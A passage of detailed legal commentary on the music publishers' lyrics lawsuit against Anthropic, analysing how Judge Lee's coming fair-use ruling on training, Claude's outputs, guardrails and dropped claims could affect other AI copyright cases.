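Her ruling will probably be most persuasive on questions that other judges have lacked the evidence to test. Unlike Alsup and Chhabria, she has substantial evidence about copied outputs, AI music, and licences for lyrics. If she carefully explained which evidence she believed and how much harm was enough, her ruling would be useful even to a judge who disagreed with her conclusion.

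Some of Lee's reasoning will be less useful outside the western states. Judge Stein, who is hearing the OpenAI litigation in New York, must follow a different appeals court, whose decisions leave him freer than Lee to count lost training fees as market harm. He could agree with everything Lee says about the purpose of training and still reach a different conclusion about market harm.

The order of the rulings also matters. In March, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary Judgment Calendar for AI copyright cases* (2026) listed fair-use motions for late 2026 before Judges Charles Breyer and Jon Tigar, both in Lee's district. Such dates often move, but if either judge rules first, Lee will have to decide whether to follow that ruling.

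### Lee's other cases

Lee's reasoning is most likely to affect other cases before her. A trial judge's earlier rulings do not bind her, but she would need a good reason to read the same statute differently a few months later. Besides the publishers' two suits, Lee is hearing a lawsuit by the music company BMG against Anthropic and a combined case about Google's generative AI.

The BMG suit is the closest match because it is also about lyrics and Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss BMG's copyright-information claim and its output claim for newer Claude models, and she will hear argument on 24 February 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026). Anthropic has not asked her to dismiss the training claim. If Lee decides in the lyrics case that training on songs is fair use, BMG will have to explain why its songs are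 different, and Anthropic will have to do so if she decides it is not.

Lee's legal conclusions would apply more readily to the Google case than her findings of fact. If she held that new works that copy nothing can never count as market harm, that would hurt the plaintiffs suing Google as much as it hurt the music publishers. But if she held only that the publishers had failed to prove lost royalties, the Google plaintiffs could still try to prove their own losses. The Google case had a July 2026 deadline for summary judgment requests until Lee put the schedule on hold, so any effect there may not come soon.

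### Settlements and licences

A ruling can change what people pay each other long before an appeals court reviews it. When Lee let the publishers' rewritten claims proceed in October 2025, Complete Music Update guessed in *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* that the publishers hoped to force a lucrative settlement. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion and agreed to pay the book authors.

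The lyrics case alone gives the publishers limited leverage. Statutory damages for 499 songs would total between about $374,000 and $75 million, which is small compared with what the book authors received. The publishers have more leverage in the second suit, which covers about 41 times as many works. If Lee finds that training infringes, they can ask for much more to settle both suits together, and other music companies would want similar terms. Sony Music and Warner Chappell have also sued Anthropic, accusing it of a "brazen campaign" to take lyrics and sheet music, according to Law360's *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over 'Brazen' IP Theft*.

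If Lee finds that training is fair use, the price of a license to train on lyrics should fall, because developers could copy lyrics from public web pages for free. Publishers could still sell the right to show users complete lyrics. Neither side would treat her decision as final while the Ninth Circuit could reverse it, so prices would probably move less than they would after a final ruling.

AI companies could win on training and still have to pay settlements, as Anthropic's deal with the book authors showed. The court set aside roughly $101.5 million of that settlement for the authors' lawyers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*. Fees that large give law firms good reason to keep looking for evidence of pirated sources, however Lee rules on training.

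A settlement could also limit her influence. If the parties settled before she ruled, there would be no decision to cite, and if they settled afterwards, there would probably be no appeal.

### A Ninth Circuit ruling

Of these routes, only an appeal could bind other judges. If the Ninth Circuit decided whether dilution counts as market harm, the judges handling AI suits against Google, Meta and Nvidia in northern California would have to follow that decision instead of choosing between Alsup's and Chhabria's views.

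Within a month of the *GitHub* decision, Anthropic had relied on it in both the lyrics case and the BMG suit. An appellate ruling on training would affect many more claims, because nearly every AI copyright plaintiff complains about training and only some complain about missing copyright notices.

The authority would belong to the appeals court, though, not Lee. Appeals judges decide questions of law afresh, so they could uphold her result for different reasons or reject her reasoning altogether. She would settle which facts the parties really dispute and set out the evidence. That could still be valuable, since the Ninth Circuit would see what happens when a model does give users the text it learned from. The thirteen authors who lost to Meta are also trying to reach the Ninth Circuit, so an appeal from Lee's ruling might not get there first, and it is unlikely to be quick.

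### Why the effect could be small

Fair-use rulings depend heavily on evidence, so later judges can easily distinguish them. Barceló wrote that Chhabria's decision for Meta rested on the record in that case and did not approve AI training in general. He called it "a preview of the next fight, not the last word". Judges may well treat Lee's ruling as similarly limited to its evidence.

Lyrics are also unusual because they are short enough for a chatbot to reproduce in full in one answer, and because a few companies control millions of them and already license them in bulk. If Lee relies on those facts to rule against Anthropic, a novelist or a photographer will have trouble using her decision. A win for Anthropic would be easier to apply to other cases, because a developer that is allowed to copy lyrics despite a working licence market has an even stronger case for copying blog posts.

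Plaintiffs have been building cases that could survive even if courts find that training is fair use. The publishers' second suit alleges torrenting. Sony and Warner Chappell say Anthropic scraped websites and cut up physical copies of music to scan them. Another music company alleges that Anthropic pirated songs from the internet, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*. Lee could approve training on lyrics without deciding whether Anthropic obtained other files lawfully.

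The OpenAI litigation in New York may also overshadow her ruling. It combines about a dozen suits, including those of the Authors Guild and *The New York Times*, and both sides asked Stein in September to rule without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 outside briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*), more than nine times as many as in the lyrics case. Neither judge's decision will bind other judges, but Stein's will cover books, journalism and the best-known chatbot. Authors and news organisations elsewhere would probably find it easier to compare their cases with his.

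The reporters are probably right if they mean that lawyers in dozens of suits will cite Lee's ruling. The ruling is much less likely to determine how those suits end. Lee may not even choose a winner on fair use, since she could deny both requests, as Bibas did in *Ross* before he reconsidered.

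## What a ruling for either side would mean for training claims in other lawsuits

The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World had counted 139 US copyright lawsuits over AI by 31 August 2026 (*Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States*, 2026), up from 65 the previous December (*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States*, 2025). That is an average of about eight new suits a month. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight more in November, so the total had probably reached about 160 by early December. Fewer are still active, because the website's map includes suits that have ended, such as the book authors' case against Anthropic.

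More than half of the 139 suits are less than a year old, so few of those can be near a ruling on fair use. Apart from the lyrics case, the website's calendars list six suits that are closer to one, though several of the dates have since changed.

### Six cases closer to a ruling

The next hearing is in *Mosaic*, in which book authors are suing the AI developer MosaicML and its parent company, Databricks. MosaicML has admitted downloading Books3, a collection of pirated books, and the books in the RedPajama dataset. Judge Charles Breyer had planned to hear both sides' requests for summary judgment on 30 October. According to PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026), the court moved the hearing two weeks beforehand to 18 December, by video only, without giving a reason. Breyer sits in the same district as Lee and could rule before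 she does.

The largest dispute is the combined litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. Five groups of news publishers, including *The New York Times* and Ziff Davis, the owner of CNET, say the companies copied more than 10.8 million works. PPC Land reports that the publishers and both companies asked for summary judgment on 4 September. Book authors suing on behalf of a class filed their own request the same day, according to the Authors Guild (2026).

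OpenAI answered the news publishers on 23 October, arguing that training on their articles was transformative (summarised in PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion*, 2026). The publishers filed their own answer the same day, which PayAuthors covers in *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Final briefs were due on 6 November under an order that ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported earlier in the year. OpenAI and Microsoft both want oral argument, but Stein had not set a date as of September and had not yet taken up the requests when Hendrix wrote about the case on 11 November.

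Book authors are also suing the chipmaker NVIDIA, which they say used Books3 to train its own language models. Judge Jon Tigar, another of Lee's colleagues, has that case. One of the website's calendars gives 23 November as the deadline for the last briefs, and the other gives 4 December. Neither lists a hearing.

Three record companies sued Suno, a service that makes complete songs from typed descriptions, in a case before Judge Dennis Saylor in Massachusetts. One has settled. For the other two, the deadline to request summary judgment was August 2026 on one calendar and 8 January 2027 on another. The later date fits an extension that was under discussion at the time. In late November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media*, Judge Lin in northern California took charge of five more music cases against Suno, so Saylor may not be the only judge to decide whether its training was fair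 use.

Lee is also hearing a class action against Google by authors and visual artists. Its schedule is on hold, and the plaintiffs have asked for a summary judgment hearing no later than 10 March 2027. Seven textbook authors want to join the case and lead a group of their own. Google and the existing plaintiffs' lawyers opposed them in October, according to PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026).

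The oldest of the six cases will probably finish last. Visual artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, in the first copyright class action over image generators, and later added Runway. Judge William Orrick moved the hearing on class certification and summary judgment in February and again in September, when he set it for 29 September 2027, though one calendar still showed the old date of 4 November 2026. "I do not expect to grant any further continuances," he wrote, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

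### If dilution does not count as harm

Lee could hold, as Alsup did, that copyright does not protect songwriters from new songs that copy nothing. This would help other AI companies more than any other way Anthropic could win, because it is a rule of law that a plaintiff could not overcome even with much better evidence of lost income than the music publishers have.

The effect would be greatest in the Google case, where Lee would be applying her own rule. The authors and artists there would have to show that Google's models output copies of their work, or that they lost a real market for licences. The book authors suing MosaicML and NVIDIA would be affected nearly as much. Language models seldom reproduce much of a book, so dilution is probably the best market argument most book authors have. Judges Breyer and Tigar would have two colleagues against the dilution theory and only Chhabria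 for it. No appeals court has reviewed Chhabria's view, and Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, noted in July that there was no early appeal of Chhabria's fair-use ruling.

Stein would have less need of Lee's ruling because OpenAI has already quoted 20 outside briefs to him, including the US government's, and several of them argue against dilution (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The news publishers also claim lost website visits and lost licences, so they could drop the dilution argument and still have a case on market harm. The book authors in the same litigation would have fewer other arguments to rely on.

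A ruling from Lee against dilution would also help Suno. The Copyright Act lets anyone make a new recording that imitates an old one, as long as it does not reuse the actual sounds. Suno can therefore argue that Congress already accepts the kind of competition the record companies object to, and the ruling would fit that argument.

But Suno would still have to defend the purpose of its copying. In February, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) saw a consensus developing among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are general-purpose models. Suno copied recordings to build a product that makes recordings, which looks more like Ross copying headnotes to build a rival to Westlaw. The image generators in the Stability AI case have the same weakness. If Lee ruled for Anthropic mainly because Claude can write code and letters as well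 as songs, the record companies and the artists could quote her reasoning against products that make only music or only images.

### If the publishers only failed to prove it

Anthropic could also win the way Meta won before Judge Chhabria, because the publishers did not show enough harm from Claude. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Meta's use was so transformative that the suing authors had to win decisively on market harm. They offered almost no evidence of it. A similar ruling for Anthropic would leave the dilution theory available to other plaintiffs and show them what evidence they need.

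Some plaintiffs could no longer bring that evidence. In the Mosaic and OpenAI cases, both sides have already put their evidence before the judge, and judges do not often let a party add more at that stage. The artists suing Stability AI have a little more time. Their opening expert reports are due on 8 December, too early to take account of Lee's ruling, but they can file reply reports until 11 March 2027. The Google plaintiffs are better placed because their schedule is on hold. The music publishers are too, because they could try to fill the gap in their second suit, where Anthropic has not asked Lee to dismiss the training claim.

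The news publishers have the most reason to worry about a ruling of this kind, because some of the evidence against them resembles the evidence against the music publishers. Universal told investors it saw no sign that dilution was a material problem. Ziff Davis reported 3.5% revenue growth for 2025 and did not name generative AI as a material risk in its annual report, and the *Times* passed its goal of 12 million subscribers. OpenAI relies on all of this, according to PPC Land. Its economist, Avi Goldfarb, also found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the plaintiffs' websites any less. Anthropic's experts reached a similar conclusion about people looking up lyrics. If Lee found their evidence persuasive, OpenAI would bring that to Stein's attention within days.

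This evidence is weaker than it looks. In August 2026 Ziff Davis wrote down the value of its health websites by $54.8 million as their advertising revenue fell. A publisher can also grow while losing potential readers to AI. The news publishers argue that such figures are irrelevant because the AI companies bear the burden of proof.

That makes Lee's explanation more important than the outcome. If she says that Anthropic's experts met its burden and that the publishers then needed figures of their own, every defendant with an economist could use that reasoning. If she says only that nobody has traced a royalty-earning song to Claude, Stein could learn very little about newspapers from her ruling.

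### If Claude's answers count against the training

Market substitution is the narrowest ground on which the publishers could win on training. Lee could find that Claude draws readers away from licensed lyrics sites and hold that this harm weighs against fair use for the copying done to train it. Other plaintiffs could rely on her reasoning only if they had evidence of outputs that substitute for their own works.

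A ruling for the publishers would most help other music companies suing over Claude. BMG, Sony Music and Warner Chappell also own lyrics, which are short enough for Claude to reproduce in full. These companies would still need examples involving their own songs, and the publishers' second complaint fell short on that point.

In New York, OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word passages in 20 million chats, so a ruling about text that a chatbot reproduces would do little to help the news publishers. Their better evidence of substitution concerns people who get an answer from a chatbot and never open the article. According to their brief, Microsoft's records show that users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to the publishers' sites less often than users of ordinary Bing search did. The figures are redacted in the public version.

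But Copilot answers such questions partly by "grounding", or looking up web pages and basing the reply on them. It can use an article published the same day, which no model has trained on. A ruling from Lee would help the publishers argue that an AI answer can replace the original, but they would still have to show that they lost readers because of training rather than the look-up. They are pursuing the grounding claim only against Microsoft for now, because Stein has not yet decided a request for sanctions against OpenAI.

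The Mosaic and NVIDIA cases would hardly change. They are about gathering books and training on them. The public does not use either company's models the way it uses ChatGPT or Claude, so few readers can have gotten a novel's text from a MosaicML model instead of buying the book.

For the record companies and the visual artists, the value of such a ruling depends on how closely the AI-generated songs and pictures resemble the originals. A song in the style of a 1970s soul record might draw listeners away from that record. Because copyright doesn't protect style, that loss would count only if Lee accepted the theory of market dilution.

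### If the songs Claude writes count against it

A win for the publishers on dilution would affect far more lawsuits, since plaintiffs wouldn't need to find copied lines. It would help other plaintiffs even if Lee left the amount of harm to a jury, because she would have confirmed that dilution counts as harm.

Book authors would gain the most from a decision for the music publishers, which would apply the theory to evidence. Chhabria did not need the theory to decide his case. The authors suing OpenAI, MosaicML, NVIDIA and Google could cite the decision, and those before Breyer and Tigar could argue that two judges in the district now agree.

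Visual artists could use it in much the same way. A client who once paid an illustrator can now get a picture from Midjourney in seconds, and the picture need not resemble anything the illustrator drew. The artists would have trouble proving that copying *their* pictures caused the lost business. Chhabria's approach would help them, because he compared the model with one trained on no copyrighted work. If Lee instead asked what the 499 lyrics had added to Claude, an individual painter with a few dozen pictures online would struggle to show any effect under the same test.

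The news publishers have already based a dilution argument on Chhabria's remark that markets for news may be especially vulnerable. They complain of "pink slime", cheap text that passes for local journalism. They calculate from OpenAI's prices that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. Their brief also describes Prism News, which they say runs 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

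This evidence is more concrete than the publishers' evidence about Claude because it links the flood to a price and a named business, but it fits the works in the case less well. OpenAI says more than 95% of the *Times* works at issue appeared before the company was founded in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. An AI-written story about this week's council meeting takes no readers from a 1960s article on a different council. Old songs still compete with new ones, because people keep streaming them and both earn from the same royalty pool. So although Chhabria thought news was more exposed than novels, a dilution ruling about lyrics may suit novelists better than the owners of a newspaper archive.

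Record companies are also paid from those streaming pools, and Suno produces finished songs that listeners can play instead of theirs. On the facts, the record companies have a stronger dilution claim against Suno than the music publishers have against Anthropic. But Universal is one of those companies, so Suno can quote the same statement to investors that Anthropic quotes.

### If lost licence fees count

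To rule for the publishers on lost training fees, Lee would first have to find, under *Tresóna*, that training on lyrics was not transformative. That finding would hurt AI companies more than the ruling on fees, because if training a general chatbot on lyrics served no new purpose, Google would have trouble explaining why training one on novels did.

The second step would help owners who already sell what the AI company took, as the news publishers do. The *Times* licenses its work to one AI company and is suing three others. OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million *Times* articles, published between 1987 and 2007, from the Linguistic Data Consortium. According to the publishers' brief, the licence allowed only non-commercial language education, research and technology development. If that is right, *Times* articles were available for language research on stated terms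 before ChatGPT existed, and OpenAI went beyond those terms.

Stein might not need Lee's opinion on this, though, because his appeals court already counts lost fees more readily than the Ninth Circuit does.

In the Suno case, the record companies can point to the deals that music companies have signed with Udio, which makes songs in a similar way. Those deals are evidence of what training on recordings is worth, and they are stronger evidence than the lyrics case has of what lyrics are worth to a chatbot. But two of the three record companies that sued Udio have settled with it, and the price of a licence that helps to end a lawsuit may partly reflect the cost of continuing to fight.

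Individual authors and artists would gain less from such a ruling. Book rights are scattered among individual authors, as Meta found, and an illustrator is even less likely to have sold anyone a training licence. Getty Images, which sued Stability AI separately and whose business is licensing pictures, could use the ruling far more easily than the artists whose case is before Judge Orrick.

### If Lee divides the result

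Lee may well divide the case, judging by her "slice and dice" question, which Law360 reported. The simplest division would allow the training and leave Anthropic liable for lyrics that Claude repeats. Other AI companies would treat that as a win on training. It would help OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA and Databricks, which train general-purpose language models, more than it would help Suno and the image generators.

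She could also rule differently on different parts of the training. Anthropic says it collected lyrics along with the rest of the public web, while the publishers say it went on to train Claude to supply them. Lee could find that the general training was fair use and the later training was not. That would hurt companies that sought out a particular kind of work. MosaicML downloaded collections of books, and a song generator needs recordings. OpenAI tells Stein, much as Anthropic tells Lee, that it trained on a broad and undifferentiated mass of internet text, but a collection made up entirely of *Times* articles does not fit that description.

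Stein could take a similar approach in his case. The news publishers have split the alleged copying into five stages and want judgment on each. Four of them are acquiring articles, training on them, grounding and outputs, and the name of the fifth is redacted in their public brief. If Lee judged Anthropic's conduct step by step and explained why, Stein would have an example to follow, and the companies might win on one stage and lose on another. If she treated everything from collection to Claude's answers as a single use, the news publishers could argue that whether OpenAI's training is fair use depends on how ChatGPT affects their readership.

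### Questions the lyrics case does not raise

Even a clear ruling on training would leave much undecided in other cases. The briefs before Lee barely address pirated sources, which the music publishers left for their second suit. MosaicML's download of Books3 is central to the Mosaic case, so even if Breyer fully agreed with a ruling by Lee in Anthropic's favour, he would still have to choose between Alsup's and Chhabria's views of piracy. Tigar would face the same choice in the NVIDIA case.

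Lee can also largely assume that the copying happened. Anthropic told her in April that it had trained Claude on the lyrics, along with a vast amount of other copyrighted material, according to PayAuthors. OpenAI concedes much less, saying there is no evidence that it used about 4.5 million of the 10.8 million works in training. The *Times* and the Daily News group are asking for judgment only on articles that closely match text in the companies' files, sharing at least 80% of their three-word sequences and one run of 16 words. They would leave the rest to a jury.

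Some of the news publishers' works are also far less creative than a song. OpenAI has picked out a set of sports results from July 1941, a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics and a list of snowfall totals in Colorado. Copyright in such works is thin because it doesn't cover facts. A ruling against Anthropic that stressed the creativity of lyrics would hardly help the publishers with these works.

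OpenAI has another defence with no counterpart in the lyrics case. In March 2023 it told websites how to block the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT, and it says that publishers who did not block it gave OpenAI an implied licence. *Times* employees discussed the announcement that April, and the paper blocked the program a year later. The defence concerns pages ChatGPT looks up for users, so Stein would have to decide it whatever Lee said about training.

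Fair use is a defence only to copyright infringement, so it doesn't apply to a few of the suits. On 24 November the Chicks and 15 others joined the country singer Jason Isbell's class action against Suno in Boston. The musicians make no copyright claims and rely instead on their right to control the commercial use of their identities and on an Illinois law about biometric data.

### Which training claims each ruling would affect

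The table shows which side each ruling would help on training claims, and roughly how much. "Suno" refers to the record companies' case in Massachusetts.

| Lee's ruling | Side it helps | OpenAI and Microsoft | Mosaic | NVIDIA | Google | Stability AI | Suno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution never counts | AI companies | Some; more against book authors | Much | Much | Most, with the same judge | Some | Some |
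| Publishers failed to prove harm | AI companies | Some, if Stein sees similar evidence | Some, as the evidence is in | Some | Little | Little | Little |
| Claude's answers replace lyrics sites | Copyright owners | Little on training | Hardly any | Hardly any | Depends on outputs | Depends on outputs | Depends on outputs |
| Dilution counts | Copyright owners | Much for books, less for old news | Much | Much | Most | Much | Much |
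| Lost training fees count | Copyright owners | Some for news publishers | Little | Little | Some | Little for individual artists | Much |
| Training is fair, recited lyrics are not | AI companies | Much | Some, as piracy remains | Some, as piracy remains | Most | Little | Little |
| Web sweep is fair, targeted training is not | Copyright owners | Some | Much | Much | Depends on the evidence | Some | Much |

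## What a ruling for either side would mean for output claims

The lyrics case differs from the book rulings of June 2025 because of Claude's answers. Hardly any copied text had reached users in the book cases, so neither judge had to decide who is responsible when a chatbot reproduces a protected work. The music publishers have asked Lee to decide that, and they say their investigators got exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs from Claude.

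Judge Lee's answer may depend on the kind of output, so Anthropic could be liable for some outputs and not others. The publishers' March motion, Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), describes three kinds: lyrics that a user asked for, lyrics that turned up in answers to other requests, and "new" lyrics that Claude wrote.

### One song, three kinds of answer

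In a hypothetical song called "Kettle for Two", a woman whose husband has left sings, "Your coat's still hanging on the kitchen door, and I fill the kettle for two."

If a user asks for the words to "Kettle for Two" and Claude prints them all, the answer plainly copies protected expression, and fair use is unlikely to excuse it. In *Leadsinger v. BMG* (2008), which binds Lee, the Ninth Circuit refused to find fair use for a karaoke device that showed lyrics on a television screen. The publishers also cite a 1985 Supreme Court decision against a magazine that printed about 300 words from a manuscript of more than 200,000. On this part of the case, Anthropic mainly argues that it did not make the copy.

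A user might ask for a poem to cheer up a friend who is getting divorced and get one containing the lines about the coat and the kettle. The publishers, citing Anthropic's own records, say this has happened to real users. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Infringement on a massive scale*, lyrics appeared when people asked for translations, guitar chords, homework help, articles written to rank well in search engines, and new songs on a given topic. In an example from the original complaint, someone asked Claude for a song about the death of Buddy Holly and it returned parts of "American Pie".

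Whether such an answer infringes depends on how much of the song it copies. Copyright does not protect a title or a short phrase, so "a kettle for two" alone would not infringe. Two full lines from the chorus might be enough, because they are the part people remember. A Spanish translation of the whole song would also infringe, even though it shares no words with the original, because the copyright owner controls translations.

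Fair use is hardest to predict for these stray lyrics. A student's essay that quotes both lines to discuss how songs describe grief has a good defence, because it comments on the song. The defence is weaker for the poem for the divorced friend, which uses the lines for their original purpose. Lee's remark that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, which Law360 reported, is hard to reconcile with *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix*. In that 2020 decision, the Ninth Circuit rejected fair use for a book that combined *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* with *Star Trek*, because the book did not comment on Dr. Seuss's work. The publishers rely heavily on the decision, and Lee would have to follow it unless she found that Claude's mixtures serve a purpose the *Star Trek* book lacked.

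Finally, a user might ask for a country song about living alone after a separation, and Claude might write one about a second toothbrush. The song has the same theme as "Kettle for Two" but none of its lyrics. It copies no protected expression, so there is no infringement for fair use to excuse. The Ninth Circuit applied the same principle in *Yonay v. Paramount* (2026), when the heirs of a journalist whose magazine article had inspired *Top Gun* sued over the sequel and lost.

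The toothbrush song can therefore count against Anthropic only as evidence of market dilution, which is an issue in the training claim. Even if Lee fully accepted the dilution theory, songwriters could not sue over new songs that copy nothing.

### Who caused the copy?

To win on direct infringement, the publishers must show volitional conduct, which in the Ninth Circuit concerns causation and has little to do with intent. A judge asks whether the defendant's own conduct was the immediate cause of the copy or whether it merely ran a system that someone else used to make the copy.

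To support Anthropic's view that the user makes the copy, the Electronic Frontier Foundation stresses how much users contribute. It argues that the publishers ignore the millions of people who choose what to ask for, and that a person who keeps adjusting prompts until the result is right is creating something with the help of a machine. That fairly describes someone working on the toothbrush song, but not someone who types the title of a hit and reads the result.

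EFF also compares Claude to the videotape recorder, which film studios tried to stop in the 1970s. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony, the manufacturer, in 1984. But the studios had accused Sony of contributing to copying by its customers, so the decision is mostly about secondary infringement, which the publishers no longer allege in this case. Sony also sold its recorders without any films, whereas Claude can reproduce the lyrics of a song that the user has never had a copy of.

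The publishers answer that Anthropic chose the training data, put it on its own servers and built the system that sends lyrics to users. They rely on *VHT v. Zillow*, a case about photographs on a property website, in which the Ninth Circuit said that a company acts volitionally if it "selected any material for upload, download, transmission, or storage". The publishers also cite a 2021 trial court decision against Redbubble, an online marketplace that prints designs on T-shirts and mugs. The judge in that case held that a fully automatic process can still be volitional if the company designed the software to carry it out for its own profit.

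The *Zillow* decision helps the publishers less than the quotation suggests. The court distinguished photographs that arrived through automatic feeds from those Zillow's staff had picked. Anthropic can say that its crawlers collected "Kettle for Two" along with billions of other pages and that no employee picked it. The publishers would then have to rely on their evidence that Anthropic trained Claude specifically to answer requests for lyrics. Also, choosing training data clearly causes the training copy, but a judge could find that the copy in Claude's answer has a later and more direct cause.

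Anthropic's argument works best when users request specific lyrics. The fan who asks for "Kettle for Two" has chosen the song, much as Cablevision's subscribers chose which programmes to record. The argument is weak for the user who wanted a comforting poem, who did not ask for a chorus from an existing song and may never have heard it. The publishers say that treating such people as the infringers would punish them for copying that "they never requested and could not control".

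Anthropic can most plausibly blame the user for the answers that most obviously copy a song. Lee could hold users responsible for lyrics they request by name and Anthropic responsible for lyrics its model adds without being asked. She would then have to decide fair use mainly for fragments and altered versions, where the law is least clear.

Treating users as the ones who copied the lyrics would also change the fair-use question. A fan who reads lyrics at home makes no money from them, and a student doing homework has an educational purpose. Anthropic may not be able to use those facts in its own defense if Lee finds that the company made the copies. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument from a commercial copy shop that had photocopied book extracts for university students.

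### Prompts written for a lawsuit

Much of the publishers' output evidence comes from people they hired to prompt Claude. Anthropic still objects to this, according to PayAuthors, and Lee has not decided whether such prompts count.

The publishers say that evidence gathered by a copyright owner's own agents counts toward proving infringement. They cite a 2018 decision about TickBox, a device for watching pirated films and television, in which a judge treated repeated access by the studios' investigator as evidence that users had access too. They also cite a 2015 case in which music owners sent agents to perform and display songs at the defendants' premises.

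The strength of this evidence depends on whether Anthropic or the user caused the copy. If Anthropic did, the investigator is only a witness, like someone who buys a fake handbag to prove that a shop sells them. If the user did, the investigator copied the song on the owner's behalf, which is not infringement, so the publishers would need evidence of outputs that went to ordinary customers.

Even if investigators' prompts count, they reveal little about how often Claude recites lyrics to the public, because a lawyer can try many wordings and keep the ones that work. In December 2025 Anthropic asked the court to make the publishers hand over their investigators' prompts and the outputs, according to Law360's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*. The publishers called this a third attempt to get around the protection for material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Failed prompts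 would matter to market harm, because a song that takes fifty carefully designed prompts to extract poses little threat to a lyrics site. They matter less to whether Anthropic infringed at all, since one copy can be enough.

In August 2025 a judge denied the publishers' request to make Anthropic name people who had used Claude to get lyrics, unconvinced that the case required their personal information. But the publishers can use records of Claude's responses to customers without knowing who the customers were. If those records cover many of the 499 songs, the dispute over investigators will affect only the rest.

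### What guardrails prove

Anthropic's guardrails help the company most with future outputs. The January 2025 agreement requires it to keep them in place. If they work as well as its expert says, users will rarely see protected lyrics from current models.

Filters protect a company much less once lyrics have got through. Direct infringement does not require knowledge or carelessness, so a company that tried hard to block a song is still liable if it copied the song to a user. Its efforts could reduce the damages, because the highest awards are only for wilful infringement. In October 2025, Lee accepted the filter records as possible evidence of knowledge. Because the publishers have dropped the secondary claims, those records would now help mainly to prove wilfulness.

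The publishers might also use the guardrails as evidence of volition. A company that can decide whether Claude prints "Kettle for Two" has a good deal of control over the copy. But treating guardrails as evidence against the companies that install them would give other developers a reason not to install any.

Anthropic strengthened its guardrails after the publishers sued. Federal evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a later repair to prove fault, because defendants would otherwise put off repairs. If Lee applied that principle, the publishers could not cite the stronger guardrails as an admission that the old ones were inadequate. They could still cite them to show that better filtering was possible, if Anthropic disputed that.

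Newer plaintiffs have a harder time finding outputs to sue over, and Anthropic has challenged the output claims in both the publishers' second suit and BMG's. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue, so time is also running out for claims over what the first versions of Claude produced in 2023.

A ruling that Anthropic is responsible for Claude's outputs may therefore help copyright owners who collected their evidence early the most. Anthropic would have trouble denying that the ruling applied to the publishers' second suit. When it asked Lee to pause that suit, it argued in *Reply brief in Support of Stay* (2026) that the suit "reprises" the output theory of the first.

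### The claims the publishers gave up

On 19 April 2026 the publishers told Anthropic they would no longer pursue their claims of contributory and vicarious infringement. The next day they filed Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026), in which they gave no reason for the decision. "With prejudice" means they cannot bring those claims again over the same infringements.

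Anthropic would not agree at first. In the *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lee explained that a plaintiff has to amend the complaint to drop single claims and cannot do so by notice. In May, the publishers filed an amended complaint without the two claims, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint* (2026).

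The likely explanation is *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, which the Supreme Court had decided on 25 March. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were sharing pirated music. The Court held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intends people to use its service to infringe, and that knowing about infringement is not enough. A plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

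This badly weakened the publishers' contributory claim, because they argued that Anthropic knew from its filters what users were doing. Claude also has far too many lawful uses to look like a service tailored to copying lyrics. In the same week, on 22 April, music companies including Universal dropped a suit against the internet provider Verizon and cited *Cox*, according to Media Confidential's *Music Publishers Drop Verizon Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *On same day Anthropic's summary judgment motion is due* (2026) also suggested *Cox* as the reason, but noted that the publishers had waited nearly four weeks.

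*Cox* is a weaker explanation for why the publishers dropped the vicarious claim. An appeals court had already thrown out the vicarious finding against Cox in 2024, and the Supreme Court's decision concerned contributory infringement. The publishers may have dropped both secondary claims so that they would no longer have to argue that users infringe while also arguing, for their direct claim, that Anthropic does.

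The publishers also lost their fallback in the lyrics case. If Lee decides that users make the copies, the publishers will have no output claim left, however many songs Claude recited. They withdrew the vicarious claim in their second suit too, after Lee pointed out in April that it rested on "nearly verbatim allegations". But AI Musicpreneur reports that they withdrew it without prejudice, so they could try to revive it.

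If a court ruled that users make the copies, other copyright owners would have fewer ways to hold an AI company liable for outputs. They could not sue the company for direct infringement, and *Cox* would usually protect it from contributory infringement claims. They would have to prove vicarious infringement or sue the users who typed the prompts, and few would sue a user over one set of lyrics.

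### Missing copyright notices

The publishers' other remaining claim concerns copyright management information. Federal law forbids people to remove this information intentionally if they know, or have good reason to know, that doing so will help or hide infringement. The plaintiff has to prove both states of mind, a requirement lawyers call double scienter.

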